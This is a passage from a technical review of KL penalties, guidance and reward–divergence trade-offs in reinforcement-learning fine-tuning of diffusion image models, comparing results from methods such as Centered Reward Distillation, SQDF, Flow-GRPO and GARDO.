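Guidance may work badly on a model fine-tuned to sample without it. Suppose fine-tuning trains the conditional prediction to match the base model's guided prediction at scale w_0 and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged. The gap between the two predictions becomes w_0 times as wide, so sampling at scale w gives the base model's output at scale w·w_0. If both scales are 4.5, the effective scale is about 20. If fine-tuning shifted the unconditional prediction by the same amount as the conditional one, the effective scale would be w + w_0 − 1 = 8.

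Clark and colleagues found a sign of this absorption: ReFL reached similar HPSv2 scores when trained with and without guidance. They suggest that fine-tuning compensates for the missing guidance. *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on three objectives, the last a sum of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, and then sampled it at w = 1 and w = 4. ImageReward was held out in every case.

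| Objective | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 4 | ImageReward at w = 1 | ImageReward at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| OCR | 0.971 | 0.192 | −1.68 | −0.92 |
| Preference sum | 1.519 | 1.495 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Guidance destroyed most of the learned lettering. It restored some of the scene around the text, but ImageReward stayed far below the guided base model's 0.82. On SiT, a model that generates ImageNet classes, switching back to the original unconditional prediction recovered only a little of the lost reward.

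Running DiffusionNFT on guided images failed too. The covariance formula holds only if v_old is the average velocity of the re-noised images, which is not true for guided images. An error e in that average adds (1 − 2α)·e to the update, where α is the average r at that state. Using the guided velocity in place of v_old made the collapse faster. *GuidanceNFT* instead trains a second network on the guided images to learn their true average velocity. At w = 4, it scored 0.914 on GenEval with an ImageReward of 0.68, and 0.975 on OCR with an ImageReward of 0.43. Both ImageReward scores were below the guided base model's.

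Guided training can also cause drift that has nothing to do with the reward. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) reports repeatedly training Stable Diffusion on its own guided samples, with every image weighted equally. The images still degraded, with strong saturation and geometric patterns at a guidance scale of 4 and blur at a scale of 2. Each round applies guidance to a model that has already absorbed some, which would explain the saturation, but the blur must have another cause. A KL divergence measured during a guided run of this kind therefore includes some drift that the reward did not cause.

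### Anchoring to the guided base model

Zhu and colleagues' Centered Reward Distillation trains and samples without guidance but measures drift from the guided base model. Its reward term starts from the tilted distribution, in which r(x) equals β·ln(p*(x)/p_ref(x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The method estimates the log-ratio from how much better the model denoises an image than a slowly moving reference model does. To cancel the unknown constant, it subtracts the group average from both the rewards and the estimates, then trains the model to match the two.

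A second term limits drift from the base model:

β_init·r·‖v_θ(x_t) − v_base,w(x_t)‖², with w = 4.5

Here v_base,w is the base model's guided velocity and r is the raw reward between 0 and 1, so the penalty constrains good images more strongly than bad ones. Zhu and colleagues found the usual anchor, the unguided base model, too weak because it pulls training toward poor images. The coefficient β_init was 0.1 for OCR and 0.08 for GenEval. The paper calls the term a KL penalty, but the term omits the step weights and compares velocities on re-noised samples.

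This penalty is nonzero at the start of training because the unguided model's prediction differs from its anchor's by 3.5·(v_c − v_u). Even with no reward, the penalty would train the model to imitate guidance, which would increase its divergence from the unguided base model and decrease its divergence from the guided one.

The next table shows the results of training on OCR. The first row comes from Zheng and colleagues and the others from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same set of prompts for the four quality scores. AWM is Advantage Weighted Matching, another method that learns from re-noised images.

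| Model | Guidance | OCR | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | off | 0.12 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 20.51 | 0.204 |
| Base | on | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| AWM | off | 0.97 | 5.22 | −0.64 | 20.82 | 0.203 |
| AWM | on | 0.96 | 5.35 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 0.283 |
| DiffusionNFT | off | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | off | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |
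| Centered Reward Distillation | w = 1.5 | 0.92 | 5.31 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 0.287 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | w = 3 | 0.87 | 5.28 | 1.04 | 22.44 | 0.290 |

AWM's ImageReward score is almost as high as the unguided base model's, and DiffusionNFT's is only a little lower, although Zhu and colleagues take both methods' negative scores as a sign of degraded images. Most of the two methods' gap to Centered Reward Distillation comes from guidance, which neither had. Zhu and colleagues chose early checkpoints because both methods got worse later, and the score of −1.68 in the *GuidanceNFT* experiments shows that real damage can follow.

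Centered Reward Distillation matches the guided base model's quality scores with one network call per step instead of two, but its OCR score is slightly lower than its rivals'. When trained on GenEval, it scored 0.93 on GenEval and 0.98 on ImageReward. The evidence that the anchor itself is responsible for these results is weaker. Adding the same reward-weighted penalty to DiffusionNFT reduced its plain white backgrounds, but Zhu and colleagues show this mainly in sample images. None of the scores in the table measures diversity. Guidance tends to reduce diversity, so a model anchored to guided output may lose it too.

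## Choosing the strength of the KL penalty

Developers usually choose the KL coefficient β by trial and error. They train the same base model several times with different values of β, measure the reward and the distance from the base model after each run, and plot the results. The upper edge of these points is the reward–divergence frontier, which shows the best reward the method reached at each distance.

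### Tracing and reading a frontier

On a plot of reward against distance from the base model, the base model is at the left edge. A strong penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to it, and a weaker one moves it farther right and usually higher. One model beats another if it has more reward at the same distance, or the same reward at a smaller distance. If it has more reward but is also farther from the base, the comparison is undecided, because the other method might have reached the same point with a smaller β.

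When distance is measured by the image-level KL and training reaches its optimum, the shape of the frontier can be derived. The tilted distribution maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL, so no other distribution with the same KL has a higher average reward, and the slope of the frontier at that point is β. Each additional unit of KL therefore adds less reward as β falls. In the earlier example with plain, good and glossy images, lowering β from 2 to 1 raised the proxy reward by 0.56 and the KL by 0.46, a slope of 1.2. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 gave a slope of 0.69. The true reward collapsed between β = 1 and β = 0.5. A frontier drawn only with the training reward would not show this, so the vertical axis should also show a held-out reward.

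The frontier also depends on what the axes measure. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) uses the minimum reward across images instead of the average. The best distributions are then the base model restricted to images at or above a reward floor, whereas sweeping a weight λ gives a different family of distributions. In the example with three kinds of images, a floor of 1 removes the plain images and gives a KL of 2.3 and an average proxy reward of 1.04. The tilted distribution with the same KL has a higher average proxy reward, about 2.3, but about 40 percent of its images are plain and have a reward of 0.

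Each value of β in a sweep requires a separate training run, because β affects the gradient at every update. There is no direct way to compute the model that β = 10 would have produced from one trained at β = 1.

### DPOK with and without the penalty

DPOK (Fan et al.) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward for a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", with and without the KL penalty, and scored 50 images from each model. The model with the penalty scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score. The model without it sometimes produced oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes.

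This experiment tests only two values of β, one of them zero, and doesn't measure diversity. Fifty images show how much one trained model's output varies, but not how the result would change with another prompt or training run. If the penalty helped on only 60 percent of prompts, a test on one randomly chosen prompt would still favor it 60 percent of the time. The study's human raters compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning, and both methods included a KL penalty, so their ratings don't show whether the penalty helps.

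Fan and colleagues varied the strength only for the supervised method, which trains on a fixed set of base-model images weighted by reward. Its more effective penalty is the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions on those images. They tested coefficients from 0.1 to 5, and larger values reduced the oversaturation but lowered ImageReward considerably. They think the penalty works better in DPOK because it is applied there to new images from the current model.

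They also trained on many prompts at once and scored 30 images per prompt. On 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set for image generators, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. Because the comparison is with the base model and not with a run without KL, these results show that the reward can rise without a loss in aesthetic score, but not that the penalty was responsible.

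When training on a single prompt, Fan and colleagues multiplied the reward by 10 and the KL by 0.01, which corresponds to β = 0.001. When training on many prompts, they lowered the KL weight to 0.001, or β = 0.0001. They also trained on 50,000 images instead of 20,000 and added a learned value function to reduce noise in the gradient. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", the value function alone had raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

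### A sweep over two models and two rewards

Jena and colleagues tested eight values of β: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. For each value, they used DRaFT-1 to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with separate runs for PickScore and HPSv2. Each run took four hours on eight H100 GPUs, so the full grid of 32 runs took 1,024 GPU-hours.

SDXL produced good images at β = 10, and smaller values did not improve them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down during training at larger values. Jena and colleagues judged which values were best by looking at images. Since 0.1 was the smallest value they tested, the best setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may be lower still.

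The breakdown is surprising because the optimum moves toward the base model as β grows, so the problem must lie in the training process. The optimizer may be overshooting. When the penalty dominates the gradient, each update meant to undo a small drift could carry the weights past the base model and create a new drift in the opposite direction. If so, a smaller learning rate might have prevented the breakdown at larger values of β, but the sweep kept the learning rate fixed.

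### Why a good β for one model fails on another

**Reward scale.** Some papers report HPSv2 scores as fractions, about 0.28 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and others multiply them by 100. The same β is 100 times weaker on the second scale. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a default β of 2 for the aesthetic score and 0.05 for HPSv2, with the same base model and method.

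**Image dimension.** Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents an image with 16,384 numbers and SDXL, at its usual resolution, with 65,536. If the code sums the squared differences over all of them, the same average change produces a penalty four times as large in SDXL, which should then need a smaller β. Jena and colleagues found that SDXL needed a β about 100 times larger, so dimension alone can't explain their result. The two models also differed in network size, sampler and guidance scale, and the sweep can't separate these causes.

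**Step count and dropped weights.** With the exact step weights, the path KL hardly depends on the number of sampling steps. But Jena and colleagues wrote the penalty without these weights, as a plain sum of squared differences, which is twice as large with 50 steps as with 25 for the same change in the predictions. The gradient flowed only through the last step, however, so the number of steps may have mattered less than the formula implies.

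The choice of β depends on how many sampling steps the KL penalty covers. For the same reward, Kang and colleagues used β = 2 in their own method, which penalizes one step at a time, and β = 0.04 in their version of DRaFT with a KL penalty, which penalizes all 50 steps. They made the second value 50 times smaller to match the expected size of the penalty in their own method.

A developer can use the odds formula for the tilted distribution to choose a starting value for β. If the developer is willing to make an image ten times as likely when it scores 0.05 higher on HPSv2, then β = 0.05/ln 10, or about 0.022. The formula holds for an exact KL penalty and a fully trained model, so the developer still has to measure how far the model has moved from the base model.

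### Measuring the distance

The path KL is a natural measure because training already computes it, but it depends on the sampler's noise and can be infinite without noise. Jena and colleagues instead compared images, generating 50 for each of 40 complex prompts with the same random seeds. They turned each image into 2,048 features with Inception, an image-recognition network, and then used three kinds of measure.

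The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) treats each set of features as a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2})

Recall measures how much of the base model's range of images the fine-tuned model covers. Each fine-tuned image is the center of a sphere in feature space that reaches its tenth-nearest neighbor, and recall is the share of base-model images that fall inside at least one sphere.

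The spectral distance compares only the amount of spread. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix measure the variance along its main directions, and the distance is the sum of squared differences between corresponding eigenvalues of the two matrices. A second version uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it measures relative differences.

Jena and colleagues introduced the spectral distance because FID, recall and KL all count wanted changes as damage, a problem called reference mismatch. For example, if a developer wants better lighting in every picture, making that change moves the model away from the base even if the images stay equally varied. The next table shows this effect for a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base model.

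| Fine-tuned model | FID | KL from base | Spectral | Log spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style, same variety (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Same style, little variety (mean 0, standard deviation 0.2) | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 10.4 |

The collapsed model is much closer to the base than the other model by FID and KL, but farther by the spectral distance. However, the spectral distance misses some changes. A model that used to vary the subject and now varies only the background color gets a perfect score if the total spread is the same. Pooling all 40 prompts can hide collapse within each prompt, because a model that draws one picture per prompt still shows the spread between prompts. Pooling also gives only 2,000 images for 2,048 features, so at least 49 eigenvalues are zero and the logarithmic version needs a rule for handling them.

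Reference mismatch also affects training, because the penalty discourages every departure from the base model, including useful ones. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models with Conditional Contrast* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the image model Z-Image using DiffusionNFT with a KL penalty, at a default strength and a larger one. CLIP-IQA measures clarity, DPG measures prompt alignment, and DEQA measures perceptual quality. The first column of scores gives the reward used in training.

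| Model | Training reward | CLIP-IQA | DPG | DEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no guidance | – | 0.62 | 78.5 | 3.02 |
| Base, guidance scale 5 | – | 0.88 | 86.0 | 3.92 |
| GenEval, default KL | 0.938 | 0.75 | 79.8 | 3.24 |
| GenEval, larger KL | 0.952 | 0.60 | 83.3 | 3.17 |
| PickScore, default KL | 0.842 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 3.71 |
| PickScore, larger KL | 0.830 | 0.57 | 82.2 | 3.47 |
| HPSv2.1, default KL | 0.377 | 0.80 | 80.4 | 4.05 |
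| HPSv2.1, larger KL | 0.350 | 0.53 | 82.8 | 3.38 |

With the larger penalty, clarity and perceptual quality fell under all four rewards, one of which combined several. Prompt alignment improved in two cases and hardly changed in the other two. Clarity and perceptual quality probably fell because the penalty pulls the model toward the unguided base, which scores poorly on both. This can't be the whole explanation, because clarity fell below even the unguided base in three of the four cases. Zheng, Wang and colleagues added a second regularizer that pushes the model's predictions in the direction of the base model's guidance. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, this version kept a training reward of 0.367 and reached 0.97 on CLIP-IQA and 4.46 on DEQA.

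### Comparing methods at matched reward

Kang and colleagues compare methods along whole curves instead of at one final checkpoint. Their method, SQDF, maximizes the reward minus a path KL penalty. It takes one denoising step from a randomly chosen noisy state, then predicts the final image with a consistency model (a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one). It then updates the generator using the reward model's gradient on that prediction, which avoids backpropagating through the whole trajectory. A replay buffer stores earlier states for reuse in training.

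Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score and plotted six checkpoints per method, up to a score of 8.0. At the same aesthetic score, DRaFT and ReFL had lost much more prompt alignment and diversity than SQDF. SQDF also had the best alignment and diversity at equal reward on HPSv2. They then added KL penalties to DRaFT and DDPO and varied β for every method. SQDF had the better trade-off on most measures.

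That second comparison has only three points per curve, with β values of 2, 3 and 4 for SQDF, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for DDPO, and 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04 for DRaFT. The DRaFT values span a factor of 1.3, compared with 500 in the sweep by Jena and colleagues. Kang and colleagues say they adjusted the ranges as best they could, but such a narrow range may miss DRaFT's best setting.

SQDF's strongest result comes from a different task, in which each method could query the aesthetic scorer only 15,360 times and had to learn an approximation of it. SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, and SEIKO, another KL-penalized method, reached 7.80. At these nearly equal rewards, SQDF had an ImageReward of 1.14 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.53, compared with −1.69 and 0.24 for SEIKO. The prompts were six animals that the models had not seen in training, and the scores are averages over three random seeds. SEIKO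 ran with one KL coefficient, taken from its published code, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Kang and colleagues also removed parts of SQDF to see what each one contributes.

| Version | Aesthetic score | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full SQDF | 7.87 | 0.58 |
| Without the consistency model | 7.10 | 0.62 |
| Without the replay buffer | 8.06 | 0.56 |

The versions with higher reward have lower diversity, so all three could lie on the same reward-diversity frontier. Kang and colleagues argue that the consistency model speeds up training and the buffer slows the loss of diversity. They may be right, but changing β might have had the same effect.

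SQDF's discount factor of 0.9 also changes the strength of the penalty, because it shrinks the reward at noisy steps but leaves the KL term unchanged. At the noisiest of the 50 steps, the reward counts only 0.9⁴⁹, or 0.6 percent, as much as at the last step, which is equivalent to making β about 175 times larger. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost alignment and diversity, as it would with a much weaker penalty on the noisy steps.

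### Comparing methods with and without KL

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue in *iADD* that a good training procedure does not need a KL penalty. Their method builds on DDPO and at first updates only a few of the 20 denoising steps, adding more in stages. During sampling, it also drops partly denoised images that look unpromising and copies the promising ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CLIPScore as the reward.

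iADD was compared with DPOK-style training at a target reward of 0.38 or a target diversity of 1.285. Each row of the table seems to be a single operating point, because some rows match the reward target and others match the diversity target.

| Method | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3565 | 1.3067 |
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 |
| iADD with KL | 0.3800 | 1.3002 |

iADD with KL beats DPOK on both measures. But DPOK hardly raised the reward above the base model's and still lost diversity, which suggests poor tuning. With one DPOK row, the table can't show whether another β would have done better.

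Neupane and colleagues conclude that iADD without KL is even better. In a separate experiment on prompts about animals, it reached a reward of 0.3830 and a diversity of 1.3035, each only about 0.003 higher than with KL. This difference is too small to support a general conclusion about the penalty, particularly because the two results come from different comparisons.

Even without a KL penalty, iADD restrains the model by not updating some denoising steps for part of training. Neupane and colleagues measured how strongly the sampler compresses the space of starting noises, because more compression leaves less room for different images. Sparse updates led to less compression, with a log volume change of −25,963, compared with −27,568 after updating every step. The difference of 1,605 has a standard error of 437 over 24 prompt-seed pairs.

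Their diversity measure is also weak. It is an Inception Score computed from CLIP features over 1,080 images from 45 prompts, so differences between prompts count as diversity. A model that always generated the same image for a given prompt would lose only part of its score. Neupane and colleagues partly address this in the animal experiment by measuring the distance between images for the same prompt. iADD scored 0.769 there, slightly above two GRPO-based methods at 0.762 and 0.745.

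### Showing that one frontier is better

Showing that one method has a better frontier than another requires sweeping β for each method, over a range wide enough that the best value is not at the edge. The curves must cover overlapping ranges of reward, because a method tested only at high reward can't be compared with one tested only at low reward. All methods must use the same sampler, guidance scale and prompts, and the gap between the curves should be larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

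The metrics used to compare runs matter as much as the runs. At least one reward should be held out from training, and the diversity score should compare images made for the same prompt. A developer who wants to change the style also needs a metric that does not drop because of that change. The comparison should cover more than one training reward, because Jena and colleagues found that the KL penalty did better than LoRA scaling on models trained on HPSv2 but worse on models trained on PickScore.

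Comparing two methods at five values of β, with three seeds and two rewards, takes 60 runs, or 1,920 GPU-hours at the 32 GPU-hours per run that Jena and colleagues needed. Saving checkpoints during each run, as Kang and colleagues did, gives more data points with little extra compute, but each point depends on the length of training as well as β.

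## Keeping or dropping the KL term in group-relative reinforcement learning

Developers who fine-tune flow models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept it and found that it protected image quality and barely lowered the final reward. DanceGRPO (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a closely related method, leaves it out by default. GARDO (He and colleagues) is a compromise that penalizes only a small share of suspicious images.

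### One round of training

Flow-GRPO repeats the following round a few thousand times.

1. A frozen copy of the current model, the old model, generates a group of 24 images for each prompt with the stochastic sampler. The program stores every intermediate state.
2. The reward model scores the images. Each image's standardized score within its group is its advantage A. All the denoising steps that led to an image share its advantage, because the reward arrives only at the end.
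3. For every stored step, the program computes the ratio r between the probability that the current model gives to that step and the probability that the old model gave to it.
4. The program updates the weights to increase the average, over all images and steps, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·KL_t

Here clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and KL_t is the KL divergence from the base model at step t. Setting β = 0 removes the KL penalty.

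The ratio is easy to compute because each stochastic step is a draw from a Gaussian. Its logarithm has the same form as the log-ratio behind the step KL, with the old model in place of the base model. A deterministic sampler has no such Gaussian, and it gives the program little to compare because only the starting noise differs between images. The amount of injected noise therefore affects learning. When Liu and colleagues trained on lettering, the reward rose slowly at a noise level of a = 0.1 and fastest at 0.7, with no further benefit at 1.0. Much larger values ruined the images, so they all scored zero and training failed.

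They also cut the sampler from 40 steps to 10 during training, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images have shifted colors and blurred details, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than the others. The finished model still samples with 40 steps.

Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old model, but it still allows movement back toward it. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and an image has an advantage of 1.4. As r rises from 1 to 1.2, the objective rises from 1.4 to 1.68. Beyond 1.2 it stays at 1.68, so the gradient is zero. For an image with an advantage of −1.4, the gradient is zero once r falls below 0.8. If an earlier update mistakenly raised r for this second image to 1.5, its objective is −2.1 and the gradient still pushes its probability back down.

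### Staying close to the old model or to the base model

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the old model, which generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the base model, which never changes.

Updates should stay close to the old model because the scored images came from it, so they are a reliable guide only to models that behave much like it. *Flow-DPPO* gives a lower bound on the improvement from one update. For a sampler with 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the true gain in reward is at least the estimated gain minus 180·D², where D is the largest total variation distance between the two models at any step. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The bound does not involve the base model, and it concerns only the proxy reward, so an update can satisfy it and still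 make the images worse.

The limit also resets every round, as in DiffusionNFT, so small changes can add up. Suppose each update shifts the mean of a denoising step by 1 percent of that step's noise standard deviation. The KL divergence from the old model is then only 0.01²/2, or 0.00005. If 500 updates push in the same direction, the mean ends up 5 standard deviations from the base model's, and the KL divergence from the base model is 12.5. A KL penalty would resist this drift more strongly with every update, because its gradient grows with the distance from the base model.

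Clipping is a crude limit even on single updates. *Flow-DPPO* shows that ln r, the log of the ratio between the current and old models' probabilities for a step, has a mean of −KL and a variance of 2·KL, where KL is the divergence between the two models at that step. If the divergence is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 31 percent of draws fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 by chance alone. At a divergence of 0.5, about 61 percent of draws fall below 0.8 and only 25 percent rise above 1.2. Clipping then blocks updates that make bad images less likely far more often than updates that make good images more likely.

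Two methods try to fix this. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rescales the ratio to recenter its distribution. Flow-DPPO drops clipping and computes the exact divergence from the old model, which needs no extra network calls. It blocks an update only if that divergence is above a threshold and the update would increase it further. In an experiment, blocking every update above the threshold regardless of direction made training collapse, because steps that had drifted too far could not return. Flow-DPPO's objective can also include the ordinary KL penalty toward the base model as a separate term.

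### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. They tuned the penalty weight β to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant, using 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. They measured image quality on DrawBench prompts, which were not used in training. Their metrics included DeQA, which rates visible distortions, and UnifiedReward, a general preference model.

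| Reward | KL penalty | Training score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Lettering (OCR) | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Lettering (OCR) | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
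| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

On GenEval and lettering, adding the KL penalty led to much better image quality with almost the same training score. Without it, all five quality scores fell below the base model's, whereas with it only the aesthetic score fell clearly below, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose. This is strong evidence that the penalty protects quality, because the training scores were nearly equal and so the model did not keep its quality by learning less. The run with the penalty needed longer training, and Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still produced hacked images.

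In the PickScore runs, by contrast, every quality score rose above the base model's with or without the penalty. The differences between the two runs were small, and neither run scored consistently higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore and the quality scores measure much the same thing. But without the penalty, the model's images converged on one style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures. The paper shows this with sample images but doesn't report a diversity score.

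This pattern may explain why DanceGRPO omits the KL term. Xue, Wu and colleagues write that they left it out because doing so made little difference to performance. They trained mainly on learned preference rewards, and Flow-GRPO's quality scores also show little difference with such rewards. None of these scores falls when every picture for a prompt looks the same, so a team that judged the penalty by them would reasonably conclude that it did nothing. Xue, Wu and colleagues did see that training on HPSv2.1 alone gave pictures an unnatural, oily look, which they countered by adding a CLIP score to the reward.

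### How GARDO chooses what to penalize

He and colleagues accept that the KL penalty protects quality, but argue that because the base model is imperfect, a constant pull toward it slows learning and discourages outputs it rarely generates. Their method, GARDO, changes the penalty in two ways and adds a weight for diversity.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward is suspiciously high compared with two auxiliary measures, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each of the three, it computes an image's win rate, the share of other images in the batch that it beats. The suspicion score is the win rate on the training reward minus the average win rate on the auxiliary measures. For example, if the training reward measures lettering, an image that beats 90 percent of the batch on lettering, 20 percent on aesthetics and 30 percent on ImageReward has a suspicion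 score of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10 percent of images with the highest suspicion scores. GARDO raises this share when suspicion reaches a new high over the last 20 rounds and lowers it when suspicion reaches a new low.

Win rates put rewards with different units on the same scale, but they carry little information once a rule-based reward is nearly solved. If every image in a batch renders its text perfectly, none beats another on the training reward. The gate then selects the images that the two auxiliary models rank lowest, so the penalty discourages ugly images in general.

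**Resets.** GARDO replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates if that happens first. This keeps the penalty from growing strong enough to stop progress.

**Diversity weighting.** GARDO extracts features from each image in a group with DINOv3, an image-recognition network, and finds the cosine distance to the most similar other image. If an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by this distance. An image with an advantage of 1.4 and a distance of 0.05 keeps an advantage of only 0.07, while one with an advantage of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5 keeps 0.4. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the model gains nothing by making bad images that are merely unusual.

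### GARDO's results

He and colleagues compared these changes with plain GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each GenEval run lasted 2,000 steps and each lettering run lasted 600. "No std" marks runs that subtract the group's mean from the scores but do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Method | Training score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
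| – | Base model | – | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | GRPO, β = 0 | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | GRPO, β = 0, no std | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | GRPO, β = 0.01, no std | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity weights | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
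| OCR | GRPO, β = 0 | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR | GRPO, β = 0, no std | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR | GRPO, β = 0.01, no std | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR | GARDO without diversity weights | 0.91 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| OCR | GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

On GenEval, training without the KL penalty reached 0.95 but cut HPSv3 to 6.73. The penalty at β = 0.01 kept HPSv3 at 10.17, above the base model's, but the GenEval score had reached only 0.81 when training stopped. GARDO reached 0.95 as fast as unpenalized training and avoided most of the drop in HPSv3, which ended at 9.27, still below the base model's.

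The run with β = 0.01 adds a KL penalty to GRPO and also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the appropriate comparison is the "no std" run at β = 0. Relative to that run, the penalty lowered the GenEval score from 0.94 to 0.81 and raised HPSv3 from 6.91 to 10.17. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in quality over ordinary GRPO.

Omitting the division helps a little by itself. Standardizing gives scores of 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301 the same advantages as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so GRPO trains as hard on a meaningless difference as on a real one. But omitting the division also changes the effect of β. The penalty stays at full strength instead of weakening as the images in a group come to score alike, which may be part of why the score lagged. GARDO's published algorithm keeps the division, so comparing it with this run mixes the effects of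 gating and scaling.

Several of the quality scores are also not fully independent of GARDO's training. He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among the "unseen" metrics, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. It never maximizes them, so this is milder than training on the test metric, but they can't serve as held-out evidence. The diversity measure has a similar flaw, because it averages distances between DINOv3 features, and GARDO computes its diversity weights from the same features. Among the three remaining scores on GenEval, PickScore was 22.34 against the base model's 22.40, HPSv3 was lower than the base model's, and CLIPScore rose from 28.2 to 29.4.

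Because GARDO resets its reference model, the KL penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the original base model. With a reset at least every 100 updates, a 2,000-step run changes its reference at least about 20 times. If the model moved in the same direction after each reset and reached a divergence of 0.0001 from the current reference each time, its divergence from the original base would be 20² times as large, or 0.04, while the penalized divergence would never exceed 0.0001. GARDO's protection over a long run therefore depends on the gate. In the lettering experiment, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the score from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. The decline is slow, but longer runs are needed to show whether it stops.

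He and colleagues defend the resets with a counting test. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model drew correctly 1 percent of the time. GARDO succeeded 38 percent of the time, plain GRPO 28 percent, and GRPO with β = 0.01 27 percent. At β = 0.04 the success rate was only 9 percent, so a strong KL penalty does hold back new abilities. But plain GRPO and GRPO with β = 0.01 did about equally well, so GARDO's lead over both can't come simply from a weaker penalty.

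The clearest gain from GARDO is speed. Liu and colleagues also reached 0.95 on GenEval with an ordinary KL penalty, but in a longer run. Measured from each paper's own base scores, which differ slightly, their run raised ImageReward by 0.16 and PickScore by 0.03, while GARDO raised ImageReward by 0.12 and lowered PickScore by 0.06. Someone with enough compute for a longer run would apparently lose little by using the ordinary penalty.

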